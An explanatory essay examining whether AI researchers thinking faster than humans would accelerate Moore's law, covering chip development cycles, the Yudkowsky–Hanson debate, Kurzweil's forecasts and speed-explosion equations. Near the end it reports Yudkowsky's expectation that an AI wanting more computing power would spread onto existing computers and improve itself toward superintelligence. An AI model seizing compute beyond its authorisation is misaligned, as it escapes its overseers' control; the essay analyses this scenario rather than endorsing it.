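# Would faster researchers speed up Moore's law? The thought experiments and the evidence

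## What is Moore's law, and what could its pace depend on?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the microscopic switches that do a chip's calculating. The law is named after Gordon Moore, who described the trend in 1965 and later co-founded the chipmaker Intel. According to the article *Neuromorphic engineering*, an early microprocessor from the 1970s had 2,300 transistors and a modern graphics processor has 200 billion. That is about 26 doublings in a little over fifty years.

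The brains of the engineers behind those doublings ran no faster at the end than at the beginning, which makes Moore's law harder to interpret. The physics of silicon doesn't set a two-year doubling time, so it must come from something that people and factories do. Engineers who thought faster would shorten the doubling time if it depends on how quickly engineers think, but if it depends on how long factories and experiments take, they would spend most of their time waiting for results.

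### The versions of the law

Moore's law began as a claim about cost, which Moore (1965) made in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* while he was head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. Adding components to a chip made each one cheaper, until defects ruined so many chips that the cost per component rose again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

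Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke the growth down by source. Annual doubling since 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase in components per chip. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. The remaining factor of roughly 100 came from "device and circuit cleverness", meaning layouts that wasted less of the chip's surface. Moore thought this cleverness could yield at most another factor of four, so he forecast that doubling would slow to every two years by the end of the decade. Faster engineers would have reached that limit sooner without raising it.

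The standard version of Moore's law is still about transistor count. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, fitted it to Fairchild and Intel chips from 1959 to 2013 and found a doubling time of 14 months at first and 25 months later. Some of that growth came from bigger chips, so density, the number of transistors per unit of area, doubled more slowly, every 17 months at first and every 33 months later. Density also rose in waves, which the smooth line on the usual chart doesn't show. In each wave it grew at least tenfold in about six years, then barely grew for three or more years.

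A looser version of Moore's law is about computing speed. David House, a colleague of Moore's at Intel, concluded that chip performance would double every 18 months. For decades, speed rose along with transistor counts, because a smaller transistor needs less charge to switch, so it switches faster and gives off less heat. Around 2004, chips had become too hot, and the maximum clock rate (the number of basic steps a processor takes per second) stalled while transistor counts kept rising, according to *Droplet-Based Microfluidic Thermal Management Methods for High Performance Electronic Devices*.

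The research group Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar for AI chips rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The growth was also uneven, with almost none until mid-2024 and then a very fast rise as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over sales. Both chip design and manufacturing contribute to this growth. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the gains in AI hardware partly to denser transistors and partly to designs specialised for AI.

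Arguments about the law often switch between these versions. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) refers to transistors "packed into a given area every eighteen months" and soon afterwards to computing speeds doubling in the same time. *Technology Leadership*, part of the 2016 annual report of the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC, defines the law as a doubling of "semiconductor computing power every two years". The difference matters because an AI researcher would think faster on chips that compute faster, and a denser chip does not necessarily compute faster.

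By 2026 the versions of Moore's law had diverged widely. According to *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a scholarly survey of chips with atom-thin transistors, Moore's law "no longer governs the modern transistor scaling". Memory has done worst. *The Future of Memory* (2025) reports that the cost per byte of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, has been flat for over a decade. Logic chips are still improving, but slowly. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang put the recent gain in density at roughly 20% per generation (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development*). At that rate, density takes nearly four generations to double. That would be more than a decade at about three years per generation, the interval given in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*.

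The cost version of the law is in dispute. The industry analyst G. Dan Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that the law has ended because the cost per unit of wafer area now rises faster than density. Epoch AI's figures are consistent with this, because better chip designs can deliver more computation per dollar even when transistors don't get cheaper. Chipmakers also join several chips in one package and plan to stack transistors, so the number of transistors in a product can keep growing after transistors stop shrinking.

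### How a new generation of chips comes about

A chip generation, or node, is a manufacturing technology that packs transistors more densely than the one before. It begins as research on materials, transistor shapes and tools. Universities, institutes such as imec in Belgium, and toolmakers such as the Dutch company ASML do part of this work. ASML's lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and imec and ASML developed the newest of these machines in a joint laboratory. Chipmakers also do early research. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* lists work on new transistors and memories with a horizon of eight to ten years.

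The chipmaker's central research organisation then turns the results into a manufacturing process. For TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, engineers designed test chips, made the masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and ran a pilot line in 2016. They planned to spend 2017 and 2018 on full development, which meant settling a stable sequence of manufacturing steps, raising the yield (the share of chips that work) and testing reliability. Risk production, the first manufacturing before the process is fully proven, was due in 2019. Much of this work consists of learning cycles, in which engineers change the process, run test wafers, measure them and decide what to change next.

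Other companies design most of the circuits. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. It gives customers design kits, which are files that describe what the process can make, and software firms supply the design tools. Circuit design overlaps with process development. In 2025, customers were finishing and testing reusable circuit blocks for the 2-nanometre generation while TSMC's engineers were still raising its yield.

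Meanwhile the chipmaker builds or refits a factory, known as a fab, and fills it with tools from suppliers. TSMC set up its 2-nanometre facilities in two Taiwanese cities in 2024 and began volume production in 2025. Engineers in each fab keep improving the process after production begins.

These stages overlap across generations too. In 2016 TSMC moved its 10-nanometre process into manufacturing, worked on the yield of 7 nanometres, ran the 5-nanometre pilot and started to define the next generation. A company can therefore bring out a new generation every two or three years even though each one takes much longer to prepare. If faster thinking shortened the preparation of one generation, that generation would arrive early, but the pace would rise permanently only if the interval between generations also became shorter.

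### Calendar time and subjective time

Calendar time is what ordinary clocks measure, and subjective time is time as the researchers experience it. The two are the same for human engineers, so the chip industry has not needed to distinguish them. A mind that runs ten times as fast as a human's experiences ten subjective years in each calendar year.

Suppose that one learning cycle takes twenty days of thinking and forty days of making and measuring wafers. Engineers who think ten times as fast finish the thinking in two days. The wafers still take forty days, which these engineers experience as four hundred. The cycle shrinks from sixty days to forty-two, so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. A twenty-day task that is all thinking, such as checking a circuit design on paper, would shrink to two days.

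### What might set the pace

Shared expectations about dates can coordinate an industry in which toolmakers, chipmakers and designers all have to be ready together, so the calendar could affect the pace of Moore's law, although it seems the least likely influence because a date cannot itself make a transistor smaller. According to *The real cost of sequencing*, the chip industry used Moore's law to plan its research and development cycles, and the Computer History Museum calls the law "a guiding principle for the industry". Yudkowsky raises the possibility that Intel adjusted its research spending to keep to the expected curve, but he knew of no easy way to check. If firms did work to a target, faster researchers might at first reduce research budgets without changing the schedule.

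Yudkowsky favours the view that researchers' thinking time sets the pace of Moore's law. A related factor is the number of researchers. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. One researcher working at ten times the speed supplies as many hours of thought as ten ordinary researchers, without having to divide the work among them. So if the number of researchers matters, their speed should matter at least as much, provided that the extra researchers were needed for their thinking.

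The researchers may have been there to run experiments. If a new process needs a certain number of learning cycles, and each cycle needs real wafers, then faster thinking only shortens the time between cycles. But the number of cycles is not fixed. Researchers with ten times as long to study each result might choose better experiments and need fewer of them.

Money could also limit the pace. TSMC spent about NT$246 billion on research and development in 2025, 6.5% of its revenue, and the cost of a new fab has historically doubled about every four years. A company may have to earn back the cost of one generation before it can pay for the next. Burg and Ausubel suggest this as a reason for the flat stretches in their data, when firms kept selling products based on established technology.

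Finally, the pace could depend on cumulative output. In many industries the cost of a product falls by a roughly steady percentage each time total production doubles, which economists call the experience curve. On this account, engineers learn by making chips, and the pace depends on how many chips the world buys. Faster researchers could learn more from each wafer, but they would not increase the number of wafers made.

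The number of researchers, spending and output all grew together for decades while human thinking speed stayed constant, so the long, regular record does not show what caused the trend. Several of these explanations fit the same curve and differ only in what they imply would happen if one input changed without the others.

### The two positions

Yudkowsky argues that the pace "should be a function of the engineers". On this view, chip progress depends on how much time engineers spend thinking, as they experience it, and it has tracked the calendar only because engineers have always thought at the same speed. If engineers at ordinary speed need 18 months for a doubling, engineers who think twice as fast would need 18 subjective months, or nine calendar months. He defends only the weaker claim that faster researchers should make chip progress substantially faster, not the nine-month figure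 as a precise forecast. He also limits his largest speed-ups to thinking that does not involve "waiting on the external world", and grants that fast minds would need fast tools and sensors. The claim is part of a longer dispute with the economist Robin Hanson, which LessWrong traces from a 2008 blog debate through a 2011 live debate to a 2013 book.

The opposing view is that manufacturing and testing limit the pace. Wafers have to pass through real machines, fabs take years to build, and reliability tests must run long enough for failures to appear. imec wrote in January 2026 that chip development "remains a multi-year process of design, validation, and production" while AI models change much faster. imec was explaining why the industry cannot build a new chip for every new kind of AI, and did not consider what faster researchers would do, but the remark describes the constraint that sceptics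 have in mind. Sceptics can accept that better thinking helps, but they claim that it takes up only a small part of the time between chip generations, so speeding it up can save no more than that part.

If Yudkowsky is right, AI systems that do chip research would get faster chips to run on and so finish the next round of research sooner. This could feed an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly become more capable by improving AI systems. If the sceptics are right, hardware would improve about as fast as factories and experiments allow, and any rapid improvement in AI would have to come from better software or from building more of the existing chips.

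## Why would faster engineers mean a faster Moore's law?

Yudkowsky's argument for a faster Moore's law takes up only a few pages of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Most of the work is about the broader question of how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself, and whether the gains then die out or keep growing. In *New report*, his 2013 announcement of the work, Yudkowsky described this question in terms of "reinvestable returns on cognitive investments". Moore's law is one of his examples, along with the evolution of the human brain and the progress of chess programs.

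### The exchange with Ray Kurzweil

Yudkowsky introduces the argument through a conversation with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that he says took place in 2001. Kurzweil's chart extended the historical trend in computing power until a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend the trend past the point where minds with a billion times as much computing power existed, since human engineers had produced the trend and something else would be doing the engineering by then.

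Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines were what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky interprets this to mean that Kurzweil treated the trend as the primary fact and expected the machines to appear in whatever form would sustain it. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

Kurzweil's published writing takes a similar line, though in his trend the doubling time shrinks. In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, he reports that computer speed per unit of cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He attributes the acceleration to "a fundamental attribute of any evolutionary process". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he extends the trend until $1,000 buys the computing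 power of one human brain in about 2023 and one cent buys it in about 2037. That is a 100,000-fold gain in fourteen years, or a doubling roughly every ten months. Kurzweil does forecast faster progress, but ten months is not much shorter than the twelve that human engineers had already achieved, even though by 2037 $1,000 would buy the computing power of 100,000 brains. His curve shows no sudden acceleration at the point where machines could take over the research.

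When Yudkowsky pressed him, Kurzweil suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at solving problems. The two effects would then cancel, and the forecast in calendar time would still hold.

### A difficulty curve that nobody has plotted

Yudkowsky replies that the usual chart of Moore's law combines the difficulty of improving chips with the speed of the engineers improving them. Each level of chip technology requires a certain amount of knowledge and a certain quality of manufacturing. He calls the rise in these requirements the difficulty curve, which does not depend on time. The chart shows how quickly human engineers, working as fast as they could, met the requirements. Yudkowsky concedes that the difficulty itself is hard to observe.

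A walker's diary that lists only the village reached each evening has the same defect, because it doesn't separate the effect of the road's steepness from that of the walker's strength. A stronger walker on the same road would reach the villages earlier, but how much earlier would depend on things the diary leaves out, such as how often the walker had to wait for a ferry.

Kurzweil's suggestion requires the two effects to match closely. Suppose the next chip generation would take human engineers eighteen months of thinking. Engineers who think a thousand times as fast would still need eighteen months only if it turned out to be a thousand times as hard. Yudkowsky calls this a "miraculous irregularity", since the difficulty would have to jump just as AI systems began to do research. He grants that difficulty might start rising faster later, but the faster engineers would still make every improvement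 available before then.

This answer works well if engineers are switched to a higher speed while chips stay the same, because their speed then has no connection to the difficulty of the next step. It works less well if their speed comes from the chips they design, because each advance that made them faster would also bring them to a harder problem. It would then be no coincidence that speed and difficulty rose together.

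The schedule could also hold with no change in difficulty if, as the sceptics say, most of the eighteen months were spent waiting for wafers and factories.

### Minds a million times as fast

Yudkowsky tests the idea that progress in computing hardware depends on calendar time by imagining minds that run a million times as fast as human ones. They would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and a span as long as that from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing would pass for them in 20.9 hours. He then asks whether such minds would still need eighteen months, which they would experience as 1.5 million years, to produce their next generation of hardware.

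The factor of a million comes from physics. Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times per second, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres per second. A brain-sized device could send signals a million times as fast without breaking any physical law, since even the quickest would travel at about a third of the speed of light. Yudkowsky also estimates that each neural operation gives off about a million times as much heat as the thermodynamic minimum.

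Yudkowsky calculates the energy limit in a footnote. Any operation that irreversibly changes one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the roughly 20 watts the brain uses would allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ operations per second. If the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses (the connections between neurons) each activate about once per second, a brain sped up a million times would have 10²⁰ activations per second. The same 20 watts would allow about 70 operations per activation, which he rounds to a hundred.

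The estimate is rough because the activation rate is uncertain. Yudkowsky found published figures from 0.003 to 10 activations per second. At the low end, the energy would be enough for more than 20,000 operations per activation, and at the high end only about seven, which might be too few to do what a synapse does. He also leaves out smaller, colder, reversible and quantum computers, any of which could raise the limit. The calculation makes a million-fold speed-up physically plausible, but it doesn't show that anyone could build such a mind, or that it would run on 20 watts.

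Yudkowsky had already used the same factor in a 2008 blog post, *The Weak Inside View*. Replying to a reader who preferred to extend the Moore's law graph, he pointed out that in ten years ordinary Moore's law would make chips a hundred times faster, while minds running at a million times human speed would have ten million years to think. He found it hard to believe that those minds would achieve no more than the same hundredfold speedup.

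The extreme case makes it difficult to claim that thinking speed has no effect, but it is less useful for judging how large the effect would be. In the learning cycle with twenty days of thinking and forty days of making and measuring wafers, engineers who think a million times as fast would finish their thinking in under two seconds. The cycle would still last forty days, so the work would go only 1.5 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times for engineers who think ten times as fast. To get much more, the fast minds would have to change the cycle itself, by learning more from each batch of wafers or by inventing quicker ways to make them. They would have about 110,000 subjective years to work on this while each batch was in the factory. Yudkowsky's intuition is that they would find something, and most people who consider the case will probably share it. The intuition is much weaker for engineers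 who think only two or ten times as fast.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky never lists his premises. Written out, the argument has five of them and a conclusion:

1. For decades, chips improved at a fairly regular rate per calendar year. (Observed, with the waves and slowdowns already described.)
2. Throughout that time, human engineers directed the research, and their brains ran at a constant speed. (Observed, although their computers and software kept improving.)
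3. Each level of chip technology demands a certain amount of new knowledge and better tools, and that amount depends on the technology and not on the date. (Assumed. Nobody can measure it directly.)
4. Engineers supply much of what is missing by thinking, and the time they need for thinking makes up a substantial part of the time between generations. (Assumed.)
5. The difficulty does not jump at the moment when faster engineers start work. (Assumed, because such a jump would be an unexplained coincidence.)
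6. Therefore faster engineers would reach each new level in less calendar time, and Moore's law would speed up.

The two observed premises imply nothing about fast engineers, because thinking speed never varied. The conclusion depends most on the assumption about thinking time. Sceptics who say that factories and experiments set the pace reject that assumption but can accept all the others.

The strength of the conclusion also depends on how much of the time between doublings is spent thinking. Faster engineers would speed up the trend if thinking takes up a substantial part of that time, and engineers who think twice as fast would reach the nine-month doubling time if it takes up all of it. Yudkowsky presents that figure as a "fully-as-naive extrapolation" in the opposite direction from Kurzweil's, since a person who insists on extending a curve could as easily extend progress per subjective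 year as progress per calendar year. He claims only that research "ought to go substantially faster", and does not endorse the resulting numbers or the even steeper growth that would follow if the engineers ran on their own chips.

He made the same distinction in 2008 in *The Weak Inside View*, where he was willing to predict a speed-up but not to say that "The doubling time of this exponential should be cut in half". He did not even predict exponential growth, since he thought computing might shoot up to the limits of physics and then stop.

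One reader of that post complained that predictions without dates cannot fail. The complaint is fair for the forecasts the reader had in mind, of when human minds would run on computers, because a believer can always say that the event hasn't happened yet. But the prediction about Moore's law is conditional on faster engineers, and Yudkowsky would be wrong if such engineers worked for years and chips arrived no sooner. The word "substantially" is vague, though. Nobody would expect an intelligence explosion from a trend that ran only 5% faster, and Yudkowsky says little about where between 5% and a halved doubling time his claim would become important.

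### Measured curves or hidden causes?

Yudkowsky has an imaginary speaker, A, raise an objection about method. A says that transistors per chip per year is a solid measurement that anyone can project forward, and asks, "Who measures this difficulty of which you speak?" A adds that other hidden curves might fit the same history equally well and lead to entirely different forecasts. A second speaker, B, answers with the million-fold case.

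Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the 2008 debate, held a more careful version of A's position. He favoured the outside view, forecasting from the record of similar cases and ignoring the details that make the present case look special. The term comes from psychology. People predict more accurately when they will finish their Christmas shopping if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping step by step. Imagining more detail makes them more optimistic and less accurate, and planners who know a project from the inside make the same mistake.

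Hanson applied this method to the distant future and predicted much faster growth. He counted about four occasions on which growth had jumped to a much faster rate: when animal brains appeared about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. From their spacing he judged that another jump would be substantially overdue if it did not come within a century, and that the doubling time would then fall to between a week and a month. Both men expected machine intelligence to bring a great acceleration, but they disagreed about which concepts anyone may use to predict it.

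Hanson argued that inventing an abstraction is easy, and that the only way to find out whether it is any good is to use it on familiar matters with plenty of data. A theory of how Newton and Einstein had their great insights, for example, should first explain ordinary people's small ones. He called the distant future "just the wrong place to try new things" because there is nothing there to check a concept against. By this standard, Yudkowsky needed to show that "difficulty" and "optimization power" (his term for a mind's capacity to find good designs) were useful on everyday cases before forecasting with them. Hanson preferred the models of growth economics, which hundreds of researchers had spent decades comparing with data.

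Yudkowsky answers with the Lucas critique. Older economic data had shown a trade-off between inflation and unemployment, called the Phillips curve. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that the data came from years when the US Federal Reserve was trying to hold inflation down. When it stopped in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers began to expect continuing inflation, and the curve shifted. The trade-off had been real but had depended on the policy in force. Lucas concluded that anyone predicting the effect of a new policy should model the underlying causes, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

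For chips, Moore's law corresponds to the Phillips curve, and the engineers' speed corresponds to the policy. In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky explains which extrapolations this rules out. He did not object to extending the curve from 2008 to 2015, because the same sort of people would be doing the work, but he objects to extending it past the arrival of superintelligence, when what had produced the curve would have changed.

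A reader of the post defended the graph by arguing that people in the computer industry who had planned for progress faster or slower than Moore's law, such as Ted Nelson with his Xanadu project, had fared badly, while those who "just looked at the graphs" had done well. This is decent evidence that the curve is hard to beat, but it all comes from years when humans did the research at human speed, so it isn't evidence of what the curve would do with faster researchers. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not know how to take the disagreement further.

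Yudkowsky also objects that people who take the outside view disagree about the outcome because each picks a different set of similar cases. Kurzweil compared machine superintelligence with the history of Moore's law, and Hanson compared it with farming and industry. Another participant in the online debate put it among beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true so far. The method has worked for Christmas shopping and software projects because each new case closely resembles earlier ones. Yudkowsky takes the variety of answers as a sign that machine intelligence does not closely resemble anything. He also thinks we don't know enough to make a forecast as specific as a doubling time of between a month and a year. But when he asked Hanson how surprised he would be if the series of jumps did not continue as before, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and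 a half.

Hanson's rule has its own weakness, which Yudkowsky raised in 2008. He asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson replied that it was hard to say, and that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them well. He still saw no better alternative, because a lack of tested concepts doesn't make untested ones trustworthy.

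### The 1970 question

In their debate, Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have kept to the same schedule if, from 1970 onwards, computers could have run a human-equivalent researcher in real time. Hanson referred him to his own model. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson models an economy where machines first assist human workers and later replace them. Annual economic growth rises from 4.3% to about 40%, roughly the rate at which computers improve.

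Yudkowsky objected that Hanson's model contained no minds faster than human ones and took the improvement of computers as given. Hanson had described it in 2008 as one of the simplest endogenous growth models, meaning that progress arises within the model, in this case from practice. But in the paper's abstract Hanson calls it an "exogenous growth model", one in which technology improves at a rate fixed from outside, and this supports Yudkowsky's reading. Such a model can predict how better computers affect the economy, but not how faster researchers affect the improvement of computers.

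Hanson explained that simple economic models use a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. Yudkowsky thought this hid the most important difference, between having more workers and having faster ones. A fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but several slow processors often cannot match a fast one, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. He argued that the same is true of researchers. If chips became a hundred times as fast, their owner could run a hundred times as many researchers, the same number at a hundred times the speed, or some mixture, and would choose whatever worked best. So the benefit must be at least as large as from "speeding up time by a factor of a hundred".

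That last step goes too far, because faster chips would speed up the researchers but not shorten the time wafers spend in the factory. The comparison between speed and numbers is still sound, and Hanson partly accepted it, agreeing that a model could reasonably treat the speed of workers differently in the research sector. After that, they no longer disagreed about method, only about how much research output rises with speed compared with headcount.

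In a draft of the 2013 work, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's model implied low returns from faster, larger and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model does not mean believing it negligible, and that it is "usually impossible" to build a model without leaving out something important. Yudkowsky agreed, but answered that the omissions here all pushed in one direction, so a forecast that ignores faster minds will tend to come out too low.

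Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the direction of the effect. It is hard to think of a plausible account of the chip industry in which faster engineers slow progress, and Hanson did not offer one. But the Lucas critique can't be used to estimate the size of the effect, because by itself it shows only that an old curve may fail when its causes change. Economists could work out which way the Phillips curve would shift because they had an account of how employers and workers form expectations. Yudkowsky's account of chip research is much less detailed. It consists of a difficulty curve that nobody had plotted and the assumption that thinking time matters a great deal, and he admits that models of this kind are hard to fit to limited data.

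Hanson was therefore right that the account needed testing. But by his rule, so does the idea that a chip generation would still take eighteen months with engineers a million times as fast. It looks like a simple reading of the data, but it is also an untested claim about a distant situation. Speaker A's question about who measures difficulty has been partly answered since 2013. Economists can count how many researchers each doubling takes, as Bloom and colleagues did, and engineers can time the steps of a learning cycle. These are the kind of tests in familiar situations that Hanson asked for.

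### Why Yudkowsky expects little from Moore's law

Yudkowsky does not base his forecast of an intelligence explosion on this argument. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from 2008, he called Moore's law "a red herring". He recalls that at seventeen he used to ask what would happen when computers did the research. By 2013 he no longer thought the law would play much of a role.

Yudkowsky expects better algorithms to matter more than faster hardware, and remarks that the dominant species on Earth is not the one with the fastest neurons. He also expects an AI that wanted more computing power to spread onto existing computers, because new chips take so long to arrive. Small, quick gains can outgrow large, slow ones if they are reinvested. An investment that adds 0.1% every hour multiplies a resource about 6,300-fold in a year, compared with a hundredfold for one that returns 100 times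 the original amount at the end of the year. Changes to software can produce gains within hours, while chip factories take years, so on this reasoning an AI would build factories only after its quicker options had run out. Faster engineers might well speed up Moore's law, but Yudkowsky kept the example because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones.

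## What follows if the engineers run on the chips they design?

In the thought experiments so far, something outside the chip industry made the engineers faster, and their speed then stayed constant. If the engineers are programs running on the chips they design, each better chip makes them think faster, so they finish the next one sooner. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) named this loop the "speed explosion" in *The Singularity*.

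Chalmers distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, in which machines design smarter machines. Either could happen without the other. For example, a machine could design a successor that thinks better but no faster. In his example that combines the two, every two subjective years of work produce a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, and speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years.

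### From more researchers to faster ones

Chalmers traces the speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, although the machines in Solomonoff's equations become more numerous, not faster. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many machine researchers as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more machine researchers, who would shorten the halving time again.

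He wrote this as two equations. The research community *c* grows at the rate dc/dt = Rx, where *x* is the computing power a dollar buys and *R* measures spending. Computing power per dollar improves at the rate d(ln x)/dt = Ac, where A = (ln 2)/4 gives the usual four-year doubling while the community stays at its human size, c = 1. With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and the community becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of the spending, this takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, between 21 and 22.

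Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations break down near that date. The steady fall in costs had depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and he had only "faith" that more would follow. He still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years.

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* considers faster researchers rather than more of them. The blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) quotes its opening lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. The lines first give the doubling time of computing speed as two years, then as two years of work, then as two *subjective* years of work. With that last change, AI researchers as capable as humans would double their speed after two years, again one year later, and again six months after that, with the intervals continuing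 to halve until their speed became infinite after four years in total.

In a thread he started on the Extropians mailing list, *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Hanson (1998) called this the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth. Yudkowsky (1998) replied the same day that nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would stay at eighteen months forever or that AI researchers would have exactly human abilities. He had meant to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a forecast, and had deliberately chosen a modest case in which minds became faster but no smarter.

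### Two sums with different answers

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky repeats the argument with a doubling time of 18 months. The researchers start at human speed and double the speed of chips after 18 months. They move onto the new chips, think twice as fast, and need only 9 calendar months for their next 18 months of work. The doubling after that takes 4.5 months. Each wait is half as long as the one before, so the total is

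18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 36 months.

Every doubling still takes the researchers 18 subjective months. Twenty doublings take them 30 subjective years but just under three calendar years, compared with 30 calendar years under ordinary Moore's law. By then they think about a million times as fast as they did at the start, so their next doubling would take 45 seconds of calendar time, including the time to manufacture the chips.

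The sum assumes that researchers gain nothing until a doubling is complete. They could instead benefit from every small improvement as soon as they make it. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out this continuous version in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), nine years before Yudkowsky used it in *Sustained Strong Recursion*.

Let *t* be calendar time, *y* the subjective time the researchers have spent, and *s* the speed of chips compared with the start. It helps to measure time in units of 26 months, because a quantity that doubles every 18 months takes 18/ln 2, or about 26, to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.718). For human engineers, Moore's law is then s = eᵗ. Yudkowsky's hypothesis is that progress really depends on subjective time, so s = eʸ. The two formulas are the same for humans, who experience one year per year. But researchers running on chips of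 speed *s* experience *s* years per year, so

dy/dt = s = eʸ.

Multiplying both sides by e⁻ʸ and integrating gives e⁻ʸ = C − t, where *C* is a constant, and therefore

y = −ln(C − t) and s = 1/(C − t).

As *t* approaches *C*, the speed grows without limit. Researchers who start with y = 0 at t = 0 have C = 1, so they reach infinite speed after one unit of time, about 26 months.

The totals of 36 and 26 months differ only in when the researchers receive their upgrades. In the continuous version they speed up during the first doubling, which cuts it to 13 months and shortens every later doubling in the same proportion. The stepwise sum is more natural because real chips arrive in generations, but smaller steps would lower the total. If each generation made chips 1.41 times as fast, so that speed doubled every two generations, the total would be about 31 months. The table gives the calendar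 months that each kind of researcher would need.

| Chip speed compared with the start | Researchers at constant human speed | Researchers who upgrade at each doubling | Researchers who upgrade continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 4 times | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 8 times | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 16 times | 72 | 33.8 | 24.3 |
| Infinite | never | 36 | 26.0 |

In the version Moravec considered most realistic, humans keep working at a steady pace while the machines gradually overtake them. The equation is then dy/dt = 1 + s, where *s* is the machines' contribution relative to the humans'. When *s* is 1%, progress is only 1% faster than under ordinary Moore's law. With an 18-month doubling time, the machines would catch up with the humans eight and a half years later, compared with ten years at the ordinary rate, and the equation would reach infinity 18 months after that.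 So a long, regular trend would be compatible with a feedback loop that had barely begun to matter.

### A ten-year stall and a gift of faster chips

In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined that Moore's law would hit an obstacle, with human engineers making no progress from 2020 until a hard-won breakthrough in 2030. Researchers running on chips would reach the same obstacle at the same point in their work and would also need ten subjective years to overcome it. In calendar time, the delay would be the full ten years if they reached it at human speed, 7.5 months at 16 times human speed, and less than four days after ten doublings.

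An obstacle therefore does the most damage if it comes early. In the stepwise sum, researchers reach 16 times human speed after 33.75 months, and their speed becomes infinite at month 36. If they hit a problem at month 33.75 that would take ten years to solve at human speed, they solve it in 7.5 months, and the date moves to month 43.5. If they never solve it, they stay at 16 times human speed forever. The 7.5-month figure assumes that they can solve the problem by thinking. If they had to wait ten calendar years for a new kind of machine, their speed would not shorten the wait.

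Yudkowsky distinguished a powerful feedback loop from a trivial one with the example of a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year. The bond raises the friend's earning rate, but he spends the $500, so his total earnings still rise in a straight line that is only slightly steeper. If he had a large holding that earned 5% interest and reinvested 80% of that interest, the holding would grow by 4% a year, and any extra money he put in would raise all his later income. The test is to add some wealth from outside and see how much the earning rate changes.

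For chips, the equivalent is to give the researchers hardware from six doublings ahead without the knowledge behind it. They then work 64 times as fast, so a doubling that would have taken 18 months takes about eight and a half days. Yudkowsky expected a far smaller effect from giving human engineers better computers, because their brains would run no faster.

He added that the researchers might notice nothing except that the planets moved more slowly across the sky. Chalmers similarly wrote in *The Singularity: A Reply* that people might not detect a uniform speed explosion from the inside but would probably find some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with. For chip engineers, that process could be the factory.

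### What has to speed up along with the engineers

Yudkowsky called the 2008 scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic", mainly because it dealt only with faster minds. He argued that someone would try to make the researchers smarter, and smarter researchers would improve themselves further. He had already taken this position when a reader calculated that chip speeds would become infinite in March 2004. In a thread called *The Dazzle Effect*, Yudkowsky (2001) replied that the shrinking series was "a metaphor, not a projection" and could start only once AI researchers equal to humans were running on existing chips. He expected such researchers to reach superintelligence within a couple of weeks through better software and more hardware, long before the series ended.

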